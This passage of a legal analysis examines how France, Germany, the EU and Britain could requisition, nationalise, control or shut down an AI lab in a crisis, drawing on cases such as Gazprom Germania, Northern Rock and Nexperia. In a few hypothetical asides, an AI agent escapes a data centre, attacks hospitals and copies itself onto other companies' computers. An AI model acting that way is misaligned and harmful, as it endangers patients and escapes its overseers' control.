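An AI attack that cut communications and prevented parliament and ministries from working might meet the conditions for using Article 16. The president could then order Lab P's shutdown or take over the company. In 1962 the Conseil d'État held that it could not review Article 16 measures on matters normally reserved for statutes, so Lab P might be unable to challenge its nationalisation in court. Parliament meets automatically, and the president may not dissolve the National Assembly while exercising these powers. After 30 days, the president of either house, or 60 members of either house, can ask the Constitutional Council whether the conditions still exist.

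### How Germany took control of two Russian energy companies

Germany's most important recent cases began with a minister's order, although no one had declared an emergency. In spring 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Russian gas company Gazprom gave up its subsidiary Gazprom Germania, which owned gas traders and large storage sites. A little-known Russian company took control of the subsidiary and ordered its liquidation. On 4 April the economics minister, Robert Habeck, put Gazprom Germania under the trusteeship of the Federal Network Agency, Germany's energy and telecoms regulator.

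The Russian owner kept its shares, but the agency took over the voting rights and could appoint, dismiss and instruct managers. These powers go further than the Dutch minister's veto at Nexperia.

Habeck used section 6 of the Foreign Trade and Payments Act, which lets the economics ministry restrict transactions or order someone to act when foreign trade creates a specific danger to Germany's security or certain other public interests. The ministry needs the agreement of the foreign and finance ministries, and the order lapses after six months unless a regulation replaces it.

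Section 6 does not mention trusteeships, so the legal basis was open to challenge. The government had a reasonable argument, because the sale needed its approval and the buyer had tried to liquidate the company without it. Still, the government wanted a clearer power, and the governing parties proposed amending the Energy Security Act, a law from the oil crisis of the 1970s. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed the amendments on 12 May, and they took effect ten days later.

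The amended Act allows a trusteeship over a company that operates critical energy infrastructure if the company is in danger of failing to perform its tasks and this threatens energy supplies. A trusteeship lasts up to six months, but the ministry can extend it. Expropriation with compensation is possible as a last resort.

In June the ministry moved the Gazprom Germania trusteeship to the new law. Parliament amended the Act again that year. In November, just over seven months after the minister's first order, the government took full ownership of the company, by then called Securing Energy for Europe. It cancelled the existing shares by reducing the capital to zero, and a federal company put in new capital and became the sole shareholder.

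On 16 September 2022 the ministry used the amended Act against two German subsidiaries of Rosneft, the Russian oil company. The subsidiaries owned stakes in three refineries, including a majority of the one at Schwedt, which supplies much of the Berlin region. Rosneft sued in the Federal Administrative Court and lost in March 2023. The court accepted that the business was at risk of collapse because banks, IT suppliers and other partners were leaving. It also held that the ministry could act without a prior hearing, because advance warning might have let Rosneft withdraw assets.

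A German court might well accept the same reason for securing a lab's servers before warning its owner.

### Would these laws fit a German lab?

The Energy Security Act would not cover an AI lab, because a lab doesn't operate a refinery, a gas store or a power grid, even if grid operators use its model. The Act also aims to keep energy flowing, so it would be a strange basis for an order to switch off a dangerous model. The Bundestag could pass a similar law for AI, and it can move much faster than it did in spring 2022. During the 2008 financial crisis, a bank rescue law went through both houses within a week.

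The Foreign Trade and Payments Act would be more useful, because it isn't restricted to one industry. Suppose Lab L were in Freiburg and its American parent planned to erase the German copy of a model that hospitals relied on. The ministry could try to forbid the deletion and order Lab L to keep the copy available. It might even appoint a trustee, as it did for Gazprom Germania. However, a court could find that section 6 allows this only after an unapproved foreign purchase.

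The ministry could also use section 6 to stop a German version of Lab P from sending its weights abroad. This power is potentially broader than the EU's rules on notices about unlisted items, which depend on particular military uses. But those rules limit what Germany can do alone, so the lab would argue that the government had to use them or put weights on a national control list.

If the German Lab P had no foreign owner, buyer or customer involved in the danger, the Act would probably not apply. The government of the lab's state would be better placed to act. State police laws let officers seize property to avert an immediate danger, so they could disconnect machines that were attacking a hospital. They would have more difficulty using this power against a model that had shown dangerous abilities only in a test, since the danger would be less immediate.

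### The votes that unlock Germany's defence laws

The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, gives parliament control over the stronger powers the government might need in a war. The Bundestag can approve the use of particular defence laws, declare a "state of tension" before a possible war, or declare a "state of defence" when an armed attack is under way or imminent.

| Decision | Majority | What it allows |
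|---|---|---|
| Special approval, Article 80a | More yes than no votes, or two thirds of votes cast for certain labour duties | Use of the defence laws that parliament names |
| State of tension, Article 80a | Two thirds of votes cast | Use of all laws that depend on this declaration |
| State of defence, Article 115a | Two thirds of votes cast, including a majority of all members, plus the consent of the Bundesrat | The same laws and further wartime powers |

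If the Bundestag can't meet in time to declare a state of defence, a joint committee can decide by a two-thirds majority. Its 48 members come from the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, which represents the governments of Germany's states. If an armed attack has begun and no authority can decide at once, the Basic Law treats the state of defence as declared from the moment the attack started.

Article 80a also allows the German government to apply certain defence laws on the basis of a decision by a NATO body, without a prior Bundestag vote. The Bundestag can end those measures by a majority of its members. Germany has never declared a state of tension or a state of defence.

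These votes would allow the government to use several statutes. Under the Economic Security Act of 1965, it can regulate the production, delivery and use of industrial goods to secure supplies for defence, but only when market measures would not achieve this in time or at reasonable cost. It could reserve AI chips for the armed forces or require a manufacturer to deliver servers to them first. It would have a weaker case for ordering a lab to provide access to a model, because the legislators had factories and materials in mind.

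Germany's Labour Security Act of 1968 lets officials stop people from leaving certain jobs and assign other people to essential work. Before a state of defence, the government needs a two-thirds vote to use these powers, even if the Bundestag approves other defence laws by a simple majority. The Act would affect a lab's engineers only if they worked in a field it covers, such as supplying the armed forces.

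Germany's Federal Requisition Act lets authorities demand certain services, the use of buildings, and the use or ownership of movable property, in return for payment. Its purposes include defence and averting an imminent danger to the existence of the state or its democratic order. The Act predates the emergency articles that parliament added to the Basic Law in 1968, and on its face officials can use it for those purposes without a Bundestag declaration. They might therefore take a lab's servers before they could ration its chips. It is much less clear that the Act's list of services covers running a frontier model.

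None of these declarations suits an accident at a lab. If an AI agent escaped from a data centre in Freiburg and attacked German hospitals, Germany would not be under armed attack by a foreign enemy. Most lawyers also understand a state of tension as an external crisis that could lead to war. The government would have to rely on the police and ordinary law, or ask parliament for a new statute.

### A decree in Paris, a vote in Berlin

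If France and Germany faced a serious military threat on a Saturday night, each government might want a lab's engineers to spend Sunday finding flaws in the army's software. In France, the Council of Ministers could meet that evening and requisition Lab P, its computers and its engineers. Parliament would have no vote, and Lab P would have to persuade a judge to intervene while its staff were already working.

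In Germany, the government could ask the lab to help under a contract or try to requisition its servers. To make the engineers work, it would normally need two thirds of the votes in the Bundestag, unless an armed attack had begun. If every member voted, that would be 420 of 630 votes. The governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats and the opposition Greens together won 413 seats in the 2025 election, so they would also need votes from the far-right AfD or the Left.

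Germany's requirement of a two-thirds vote in parliament protects labs from a government that exaggerates a threat, and it makes ministers explain themselves before they act. In New Caledonia, by contrast, a court ruled against the French prime minister only long after the block had ended. But the requirement also lets any group with more than a third of the votes veto the decision, perhaps when the government most urgently needs to act. A foreign power with allies in parliament might need to do little more than delay the vote.

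France and Germany differ less in their power to take over a foreign-owned company than their constitutions suggest. Habeck acted first under an existing trade law, and the Bundestag supplied a better legal basis a few weeks later. A German minister could do the same if an American parent tried to strip a lab in Freiburg of its assets. If the lab were German-owned and its model were dangerous but had attacked no one, the minister would have neither the trade law nor the defence laws to start from, while French ministers could at least argue that the threat was foreseeable.

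## EU emergency law and the treaty clauses on war

France can requisition a lab by decree, and Germany usually needs a vote in parliament first. The European Union cannot requisition a lab. It has no police force to enforce such an order, and its emergency laws mainly aim to keep goods and services moving between member states. In a shortage, the European Commission can ask companies to serve certain customers first, and it can force some chipmakers to do so.

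In a crisis, EU law matters to a lab more as a limit on national governments than as a source of orders. If France ordered Lab P to keep selling a model that the Commission wanted off the market, the EU's Court of Justice might have to decide whether a threat of war justified the order. The Court has never ruled on a case like this.

### The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act

Early in the Covid pandemic, France requisitioned face masks and Germany banned their export, even to other EU countries. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU had that experience in mind when they adopted the *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024), which has applied since 29 May 2026.

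The Act has a vigilance mode, for threats that could become an emergency within six months, and an emergency mode, for crises that severely disrupt free movement or supply chains. The Commission proposes either mode, and the Council, where the 27 governments vote, activates it for up to six months at a time. Activation takes a qualified majority, normally 15 governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so France could not block it alone.

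In vigilance mode, national authorities monitor important supply chains, but companies don't have to answer their questions. In emergency mode, the Council can list "crisis-relevant" goods and services, and the Commission can ask their suppliers about production capacity, stocks and disruptions. If suppliers don't answer voluntarily, the Commission can send a formal request with a deadline of up to 20 working days. A company may instead explain why it can't provide the information, and the Act sets no fine for failing to reply.

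The Commission can also ask a company to give priority to an order for listed goods, if the shortage is severe and persistent and the Act's other measures cannot solve it. It must tell the company that it is free to refuse. A company that accepts receives a fair price, and customers whose contracts it has to break cannot claim damages under the law of a member state. If the company then deliberately fails to deliver, the Commission can fine it up to €100,000, which would do little to deter a frontier lab.

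The Commission had wanted stronger powers. *How resilient will the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act be?*, an article in the Common Market Law Review, describes the Commission's plans to instruct companies as among the most problematic parts of the original proposal. The proposal changed significantly before it became law.

### Could the Council list a model or computing power?

Suppose the US government cuts foreigners off from American models again, this time for months. Hospitals across Europe turn to Lab P, which can't serve them all, and the French government tells it to serve only French hospitals. The Act was written for situations much like this, in which governments respond to a shortage with measures that hurt one another. It requires a crisis to be "unexpected", and after June 2026 a lawyer could argue that a second American order was not. But few governments would want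 to rely on that argument while their hospitals were waiting for access.

The Council could list access to a model, or rented computing capacity, as a crisis-relevant service if that service was indispensable to vital functions and essential for responding to the crisis. The Council could not list AI chips, because the Act excludes semiconductors, but it could probably list complete servers. The Act also exempts medical devices from most of its rules. That exemption would cover a specialised AI tool that reads scans, but not the general-purpose model it is built on.

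Listing the model would not let the Commission send Lab P a priority request for access, because these requests cover only goods. But in 2021 the Court of Justice held, in a case about sales agents, that a company sells goods when it supplies a downloaded program with a permanent licence. If the same reasoning applied here, a hospital's permanent copy of the weights might count as goods, while answers from Lab P's servers would remain a service. Lab P could refuse the request in any case.

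Listing would do more to restrain France. During an emergency, the Act forbids governments from banning exports of listed goods and services to other member states, so the order to serve only French hospitals would be illegal. The Commission could also buy access to the model on behalf of several governments so that they don't bid against each other. France's best argument would be that the Act leaves national security to the member states, but that would be hard to defend if the order was meant only to put French patients first.

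The Act does not let the Commission switch off a dangerous model. Its recitals give large-scale cyberattacks as an example of a crisis, but its remedies are for shortages.

### Priority orders for chips and military supplies

The Chips Act of 2023 already lets the Commission require subsidised chip plants to fill priority orders in a crisis. In late May 2026, Euronews (2026) reported on a draft law that would also provide this power. According to *When Chips Run Short* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, the draft keeps the old definition of a semiconductor crisis almost word for word and mainly extends the obligation to more companies.

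The Commission published the proposal, known as the Chips Act 2.0, on 3 June. Under the text in the Council of the EU's register, the Council could activate a crisis stage for up to 12 months if a serious chip shortage prevented the supply or repair of essential products for critical sectors such as health, energy or defence. The Commission could then order certain companies to accept an order and put it ahead of their existing contracts. The order could go to:

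- companies with a special EU status for bringing new chip technology to Europe;
- large cross-border chip projects with a similar status;
- companies that accepted the duty in return for public money;
- any chip company in the EU that has received such an order from a foreign government, if that order seriously affects critical sectors.

The Commission would have to hear the company first, offer a fair price, and drop the order if the company could not carry it out or would suffer particular hardship. A company that deliberately disobeyed could pay up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day of delay, so a company with a daily turnover of €10 million could pay up to €150,000 for each of those days.

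Lab P makes no chips, so these orders would affect it only as a customer. Its chips might arrive late because an order from a maker of hospital equipment took priority. It might also benefit, because the critical sectors include digital infrastructure, which covers cloud and data centre companies under a related EU law. But the Commission can't give a priority order to a factory in Taiwan, and according to Freshfields, the EU makes less than 10% of the world's chips and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones.

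Ministers debated the proposal on 24 September, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council* (2026). It was still in the legislative procedure in late October, as European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) shows, and the EU institutions hope to adopt it by mid-2027.

A separate law covers military supplies. The European Parliament (2025) approved it in November 2025, and it took effect on 30 December, according to Gleiss Lutz's *EDIP takes force*. It gives the Commission more power over civilian suppliers than over arms manufacturers. Under the final text published by the Council of the EU, a company may refuse a priority request for defence products, but if it refuses one for other products that a crisis has made scarce, the Commission can issue a binding order.

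The Commission would need the agreement of the countries where Lab P has its production site and its management. Both are in France, so France would have a veto. The law also refers to products, quantities and production sites, terms that suit a maker of electronic components much better than a company that sells a model's answers.

### The crisis mechanism of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act has its own crisis mechanism for the largest online platforms and search engines. It applies when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a large part of it. If the board of national regulators recommends action, the Commission can require a company to assess whether its service contributes significantly to the threat, take measures against any such contribution, and report on the results. The requirement lasts up to three months,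 and the Commission can extend it by up to three more.

This power applies to OpenAI because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in 2026. If attackers were using ChatGPT to plan sabotage of the power grid, the Commission could require OpenAI to investigate and respond by a deadline. OpenAI would choose the measures, such as blocking certain questions or suspending accounts. If the Commission found these ineffective, it could require the company to reconsider them, but the crisis mechanism does not let it dictate particular measures or order a shutdown. To do that, it would have to use its ordinary power to impose interim measures, which requires a suspected breach of the Act.

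The mechanism would apply to Lab P only if the lab's own chatbot became large enough to be designated. It would never apply to a model in training.

### New law in two weeks under Article 122

When existing law isn't enough, the EU can make new law quickly. Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Council adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation", in particular when there are severe difficulties in the supply of certain products. The Commission proposes a measure and the governments decide by qualified majority, without a vote in the European Parliament.

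Governments used Article 122 repeatedly during the energy crisis of 2022. On 20 July the Commission proposed that every country cut its gas use by 15%, and the Council adopted the regulation 16 days later, on 5 August. A second regulation, adopted 22 days after it was proposed, limited the revenue that many electricity producers could keep to €180 per megawatt-hour and imposed a levy of at least 33% on the surplus profits of oil, gas, coal and refinery companies. So the Council can use Article 122 to impose heavy burdens directly on private companies.

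The Council could probably use Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to respond if the United States cut off Europe's access to AI. A regulation might require labs in the EU to reserve some of their capacity for hospitals and power companies, and let the Commission fine labs that refused. This would go much further than the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, and the Council could adopt it within a few weeks if enough governments agreed.

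A regulation to halt dangerous training runs would be harder to defend, because its purpose would be safety and Article 122 is about the economy. The Council could reply that a wave of AI attacks on banks and ports would be an economic disaster. But the treaties contain no general emergency power, and the Court might well suspect the governments of inventing one. The Parliament also resents losing its vote when governments use Article 122. In August 2025 it asked the Court to annul a €150 billion scheme of defence loans that governments had adopted under the article.

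Even 16 days is far too slow if an agent is already attacking hospitals. National authorities would have to act first.

### What the treaties leave to governments

Three treaty articles could free a national government from some of its EU obligations in a security crisis, and a fourth provides a fast way to challenge the misuse of two of them. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union provides that "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The other three are in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union:

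- Article 346 lets a government keep information secret if it considers that disclosure would harm the essential interests of its security. It also lets the government protect those interests through measures connected with the production of or trade in arms, provided that these don't distort competition in civilian products.
- Article 347 deals with measures a government may have to take during serious internal disturbances, war, or international tension that threatens war. It requires governments to consult each other so that such measures don't disrupt the internal market.
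- Article 348 lets the Commission or another member state take a government straight to the Court of Justice for misusing Articles 346 or 347. The Court gives its ruling in private.

Governments have often argued that these clauses give them a general exemption, and the Court has usually disagreed. In 1986 it heard the case of Marguerite Johnston, who had lost her job in the Northern Irish police reserve because the force had decided not to arm women. The British government argued that public safety put the matter outside EU law. The Court replied that the treaty has no general exception for public safety, only exceptions for specific situations.

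In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Finland and several other countries that had imported military equipment without paying EU customs duties. A government that relies on Article 346 has to prove that it needs the exemption. In 2012 the Court considered a turntable that the Finnish army had bought for electronic measurements. Because the device also had civilian uses, the army could avoid the EU's purchasing rules only if it was specially designed for military purposes. A government would have great difficulty showing that a general-purpose AI model passes that test.

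The Court gives governments more latitude when the threat is serious. In a 2020 case about French surveillance law, it held that a government can't escape EU law just by citing national security. But it held that a government facing a genuine and serious threat, present or foreseeable, may order telecoms companies to store everyone's communications data for a limited time, subject to independent review. It had previously rejected the same measure for fighting ordinary crime.

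The main precedent on Article 347 ended without a judgment. In February 1994 Greece claimed that there was a threat of war and closed its border to most trade with what is now North Macedonia, in a dispute over the new country's name and symbols. The Commission took Greece to the Court in April. In June the Court declined to suspend the embargo, because the Commission had not shown that the embargo would cause the Community serious and irreparable damage. Advocate General Francis Jacobs later advised the Court to dismiss the case. He thought judges had few means of assessing a threat of war and should consider how the situation looked to the country concerned. Greece lifted the embargo in 1995, and the Commission withdrew its case.

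### France and the Commission give Lab P opposite orders

Suppose French troops are deploying to the Baltic states and the French government fears war within weeks. Lab P's best model is very good at finding flaws in software. The AI Office has tested it, concluded that it helps criminals as much as defenders, and asked Lab P to withdraw it from the EU market under the AI Act. The government disagrees and requisitions the lab's services. It could then give the lab several different orders.

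| French order to Lab P | What it conflicts with | Treaty clause France would cite |
|---|---|---|
| Keep supplying the model to French power companies and hospitals | The Commission's request to withdraw it | Article 347 |
| Refuse the AI Office any further access to the model | The Commission's decision to evaluate it again | Article 346, on secrets |
| Withhold the model from everyone except the French army | Nothing in the AI Act, but possibly the free movement of services | Article 347 |

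The third order is the easiest for France to defend. The AI Act allows regulators to take a model off the market but not to make a lab sell one, so the Commission would have no decision under that Act to enforce. German customers who lost access could complain that France was restricting trade. France would answer that a tool for attacking computer systems is dangerous in enemy hands, and a court would probably accept this during a real threat of war. France's position would be weaker if the Council had listed the model as crisis-relevant, because the emergency Act would then forbid the export ban.

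In the dispute over the first order, France would argue that power stations need the model to repair their software before an enemy attacks it. It would point out that the AI Act does not affect national security powers, and that Article 347 provides for crises in which governments have to disturb the market. It would also say that only the French government can judge how close France is to war.

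The Commission would reply that the threat, even if real, does not justify this particular order. France could let a few security-cleared engineers use the model on the power companies' behalf, at far less risk than keeping it on sale. Criminals who obtained the model through a French customer could also attack Germany or Poland. And if France had not consulted the other governments, it would have ignored the one duty Article 347 clearly imposes.

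The Commission probably has the better argument if the model remains an ordinary commercial product, but France probably does if it restricts the model to the army and a short list of essential companies for a fixed period. The Court's 2020 surveillance ruling suggests this kind of compromise, since it allowed an exceptional measure but required a time limit and independent review.

Whether Article 346 covers the second order depends on what France wants to hide. The article would protect the army's own version of the model, its prompts and the flaws it had found in enemy systems. France would find it much harder to use the article to conceal the version that Lab P had sold to banks for a year. The Court's customs rulings show that it won't accept secrecy as a complete answer, and the Commission could offer to send only staff with security clearance.

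### How the dispute would reach a court

The Commission normally has to send a government two formal letters before it can sue, which takes months. Article 348 would let the Commission go straight to the Court of Justice and ask for an interim order against France. Poland or Germany could do the same. Lab P could challenge the Commission's withdrawal request in the EU's General Court, and France could support the lab there.

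Lab P could also challenge the requisition in the French administrative courts. French judges must normally set aside a national measure that conflicts with EU law, and they can ask the Court of Justice how to interpret the treaties. But in 2021 the Conseil d'État held that it would not apply EU law where doing so would leave constitutional requirements, including the protection of the nation's fundamental interests, without effective guarantees. If there were a threat of war, the Conseil d'État might well side with the government.

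In the meantime Lab P would have to choose whom to obey, and its managers would almost certainly choose the French government. They could go to prison for defying the requisition, while defying the Commission would risk a fine after months of procedure. The lab might not have to pay that fine. In a 2003 case about Italian match manufacturers whose cartel was required by national law, the Court held that authorities could not punish companies for what the law had forced them to do before a final decision set that law aside. The case concerned competition rules, but Lab P could make the same argument about the AI Act.

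The Court could order France to back down, but France might not comply. In May 2021 the Court's vice-president ordered Poland to stop mining coal immediately at Turów, near the Czech border, while a dispute over groundwater continued. Poland said that closing the mine would endanger its energy supply, and it never stopped mining. From September the Court charged it €500,000 a day. By the time the two countries settled in February 2022, Poland owed about €68 million, which the Commission deducted from its EU funds.

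## Property rights, compensation and what a seizure cannot obtain

A lab that can't prevent a seizure may still be able to make the government pay for it. Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands are all parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty separate from the EU. The Convention protects property whether ministers use a requisition decree, emergency regulations or a new statute, but it leaves governments wide discretion over how much to pay. A foreign owner may also have a claim under an investment treaty. Even a government that pays in full may get little more than an office, its furniture and a computer it can't unlock.

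### When a government has to pay

Article 1 of the Convention's first protocol protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person", which includes companies and foreign shareholders. A state may take property only in the public interest and on conditions set out in law. It may also control how owners use their property.

The article doesn't mention compensation, but the European Court of Human Rights has long held that a state that takes property must normally pay an amount reasonably related to its value. Paying nothing is acceptable only in exceptional circumstances, such as German reunification. The Court asks whether the state struck a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's rights. On large economic questions, it accepts the legislature's choice unless that choice was "manifestly without reasonable foundation".

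The state normally owes no compensation for controlling property, even if the owner suffers a serious loss, so control is much cheaper for the state than taking. An order to Lab P to stop training would be control, while a compulsory purchase of its shares would be a taking. The line between the two is not always clear. When British customs officers confiscated smuggled gold coins, the Strasbourg court treated the confiscation as part of controlling imports, although the owner lost the coins for good.

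The Court of Appeal applied these rules in *L1T FM Holdings Limited, R (on the application of) v Chancellor* (2025) to LetterOne's forced sale of the broadband company Upp, in which it had invested £143.7 million. By the end, LetterOne had only one viable offer, and bidders knew the government had compelled the sale. LetterOne wanted the state to pay the difference between the sale price and fair market value.

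The court refused because LetterOne had sold Upp on the open market and kept the proceeds, which was enough in a national security case. According to Solicitors Journal's *L1T FM Holdings v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*, the judges also thought a separate valuation could delay urgent security measures. So if a British minister ordered the owner of Lab L to sell it, the owner might get only what a bidder would pay in a forced sale.

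### Paying less than the market price

In 1977 a Labour government nationalised much of Britain's aircraft and shipbuilding industries. Parliament based the price on what the companies' shares were worth between September 1973 and February 1974, more than three years before the state took over. Some of the companies had grown a great deal in the meantime. The British Aircraft Corporation's pre-tax profits rose from £13.7 million in 1973 to £53.6 million in 1977. Its owners valued the company at £275 million or more and received £95 million. The warship builder Vosper Thornycroft had £5.5 million in cash when the state took it, and its owner received £5.3 million for the whole company.

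The Conservative government that followed agreed the terms were "grossly unfair" to some owners, but it left them in place because many people had already sold shares on that basis. The owners lost on every point in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Lithgow and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1986). The judges accepted the early valuation date because later prices might have reflected the prospect of nationalisation. They also held that the state didn't have to pay the premium a buyer would normally pay for control of a company.

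A similar formula would be far harsher for a frontier lab. If a lab's value doubled every year, a price three years out of date would give its owners an eighth of what they had lost, compared with about a third for the British Aircraft Corporation. The lab would have a good argument for a more recent valuation, because Parliament needed one formula for 31 companies in 1977 and a government seizing a single lab would not. English judges have also said that compensation should be close to market value when the state takes a single property for a limited purpose. The government would reply that national security is not a limited purpose, and LetterOne's defeat would help its case.

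Foreign owners may be entitled to more compensation than nationals. The Strasbourg court held in 1986 that the property article gives foreigners the additional protection of international law, and that a state may have good reason to ask its own nationals to bear more of the cost. Lab L's American parent could therefore have a stronger claim to full payment than Lab P's French founders.

### How Northern Rock's shareholders got nothing

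In September 2007 the British mortgage bank Northern Rock could no longer borrow enough in the markets to pay its debts. By the end of the year the Bank of England had lent it about £27 billion, and the Treasury had guaranteed about £29 billion more. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008, when its shares were trading at 90 pence, valuing the company at about £379 million.

Parliament told the independent valuer to assume that all this public support had ended and that no more would come. In its compensation order, the Treasury also required him to treat the bank as unable to continue in business and already in administration, a form of insolvency. On those assumptions, he found the shares were worth nothing.

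The shareholders objected that the government was charging the bank a penal rate of interest, expected to get its money back and hoped to sell the bank at a profit. They lost in the English courts and again at the European Court of Human Rights, in *Grainger and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2012). The court reasoned that the state had no duty to rescue the bank, so its owners had no right to value that existed only because of the rescue. Paying them for it would have encouraged other banks to take risks at public expense.

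Suppose Lab P receives €600 million a year from the French state and €400 million from private customers. Its annual costs are €800 million, which leaves a profit of €200 million. Investors will pay 15 times its annual profit for its shares. It has debts of €1 billion, and everything it owns would fetch €900 million in a quick sale.

| What the law tells the valuer to assume | Calculation | Value of the shares |
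|---|---|---|
| The state contracts continue | €200 million profit × 15 | €3 billion |
| The state contracts end, and the lab cuts its costs to €360 million | €40 million profit × 15 | €600 million |
| The state contracts end, and the lab is in administration | €900 million of assets, less €1 billion of debts | Nothing |

All three rows describe the same lab, so the prices differ only because the valuer's instructions do. A court should be reluctant to accept the valuation in the last row for an ordinary supplier. Northern Rock had received emergency loans that no private lender would offer, whereas Lab P sells the state a service. The shipbuilders and aircraft makers of 1977 also depended heavily on government contracts, and the state still paid their owners based on share values.

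Northern Rock is a much closer comparison if the state has rescued the lab. If Lab P ran out of money halfway through building a data centre and survived on public loans, its shareholders could hardly expect payment for the value those loans had preserved.

### Suspending rights in an emergency

Article 15 of the Convention lets a government depart, or "derogate", from some rights "in time of war or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation". The measures must go no further than the situation strictly requires and must be consistent with the state's other obligations under international law. The government must also tell the secretary general of the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, what it has done and why.

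In an emergency, a government can derogate from the protection of property and from the ban on forced labour. No emergency can justify torture, slavery or punishment under a retroactive criminal law, and the right to life remains in force except for deaths from lawful acts of war.

Courts usually accept a government's claim that an emergency exists but examine its response more closely. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain derogated so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial, some of them in Belmarsh prison. In December 2004, the House of Lords ruled against the government by eight to one, although only one of the nine judges, Lord Hoffmann, denied that there was an emergency threatening the life of the nation. Most of the majority reasoned that detaining foreigners could not be strictly necessary when ministers had left British suspects who posed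 a similar threat at liberty.

The Belmarsh ruling could help Lab L. If ministers seized Lab L over a dangerous model but left a British-owned lab with an equally dangerous model alone, Lab L's lawyers would ask why the seizure was necessary. But a victory might come late. After the Belmarsh judges quashed the derogation, the statute stayed in force until Parliament replaced it three months later.

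A government that wanted to take over a lab would seldom need to derogate from the property article, because the article already gives it wide discretion. Derogation would also leave any investment treaty in force.

### Claims by foreign owners

An investment treaty between two countries typically lets a company from one claim damages from the other's government before international arbitrators. Wingtech, Nexperia's Chinese owner, is pursuing such a claim over the Dutch minister's veto. *Wingtech pursues international arbitration against Dutch state over Nexperia seizure* (Sterling, 2026) reports that the company notified the Dutch government on 15 October 2025, which opened a six-month period for settlement talks. Wingtech wants up to $8 billion, nearly four times Nexperia's sales in 2024. In May 2026, after the six months had passed, IO+ (2026) reported that Wingtech intended to start the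 arbitration but had not yet done so. No tribunal appears to have ruled on the claim.

Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold*, written soon after the minister suspended the order, argues that Wingtech would be unlikely to win an expropriation claim. Wingtech would have to show that the order had substantially deprived it of its investment, but the minister had not yet blocked any decision. Wingtech could also claim unfair treatment, because the minister had stretched a law meant for war or similar crises. But that law already existed when Wingtech bought the company, and arbitrators require more than a breach of domestic law.

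The Dutch government's case has a weakness too, because the treaty has no national security exception. If Wingtech proved a breach, the government would have to show that its order was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger.

Lab L's parent would have fewer options, because the United States has no modern investment treaty with Britain, France, Germany or the Netherlands. The parent could try to claim through a subsidiary in a country that has such a treaty, but arbitrators tend to reject claims from owners who reorganise once they see a dispute coming.

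The United States could also sue some European governments itself, under older treaties of friendship. It sued Italy under one such treaty over an electronics factory in Palermo, which the city's mayor requisitioned for six months in 1968 after its American owner, Raytheon, decided to close it. The International Court of Justice ruled against the United States in 1989, partly because the company that ran the factory was already close to insolvency.

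An owner can also sue individuals. In May 2026 Wingtech disclosed that it had sued three Nexperia companies and three Dutch executives in Guangdong under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, according to Orrick's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026). Managers who helped a British minister run Lab L might likewise be sued in California. Parliament could protect them in British courts, as it did for British Steel's managers, but not in American ones.

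### Researchers who resign

Suppose the British government pays a fair price and owns Lab L by Monday morning. On Monday afternoon half the researchers resign.

Article 4 of the Convention bans forced labour, which the Strasbourg court understands as work that people do under threat of a penalty and have not volunteered for. The ban has an exception for emergencies, which a government can rely on without derogating from the Convention.

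The closest precedent may be the case of Iversen, a Norwegian dentist whom the government ordered to work for a year in the far north, where there were too few dentists. He left early, and a court fined him. In 1963 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints, rejected his case by a narrow majority. Some members relied on the emergency exception, while others thought that short, well-paid work in his own profession was not forced labour.

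On that reasoning, a government could probably make Lab L's engineers spend a few weeks containing an agent that was attacking hospitals, if it paid them properly and a statute gave it the power. It would have a much weaker case for making them develop the next model. The new owner couldn't use ordinary English law to make them do research, because a 1992 statute forbids courts from ordering employees to work, though a court can sometimes stop someone from joining a competitor during their notice period.

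### Weights, passwords and cloud accounts

Lab L's copy of the weights could be useful even without the researchers. If the model has a trillion numbers of one byte each, the file is one terabyte, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight 192-gigabyte AI chips. The government might be able to run the model for a small group of officials on the lab's own computers, although serving every hospital would take many more machines.

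But the file may be encrypted, with the key in California. With the right permission, British police can order people to disclose a key they hold, and in national security cases refusing can mean up to five years in prison. That order is useless if nobody in London has the key. Even readable weights need the right software to run. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, and engineers might have to adapt a model built for those chips before it could run on Nvidia's.

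If the parent manages the staff's logins, it can also lock them out of their email, code and test results. If the parent, rather than Lab L, rents the cloud computers the lab uses, buying Lab L's shares would give the government no right to use them. The government could requisition machines in Britain from the cloud company, but it might find only encrypted data on them.

Bargaining over compensation may be the government's best way to get what it is missing. It could offer the parent more than the legal minimum in return for the keys, several months of technical help and a licence for future versions. The parent would have some reason to accept, since a lab it has locked is worth little to anyone else. The US government could still forbid the deal under its export controls.

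### Stopping a lab is easier than running one

Hardly any of these problems matter if the government only wants the lab to stop. Officials can disconnect a server without its password, encrypted weights cannot be run without power, and researchers who resign in protest are no longer training the model. Judging requisition and nationalisation only by whether the state ends up with a working lab can therefore understate their power.

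Stopping is also easier to defend in court, and cheaper, because it usually counts as control. In the 1990s British ministers banned the sale of a cheese because of a food poisoning risk. The Court of Appeal doubted that the ban had deprived the merchants of their property, because no one else had acquired the cheese. Ministers could make the same argument about a model they had forbidden anyone to run. If they deleted the only copy, the owner could argue more strongly that they had taken its property, though ministers could still compare the deletion to the confiscation of the smuggled coins.

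An order to shut down Lab L would not bind its parent company in California. Officials would also have to keep checking that nobody had restarted the work elsewhere in Britain. If an agent had already copied itself onto other companies' computers, the government would need the lab's engineers to help find the copies.
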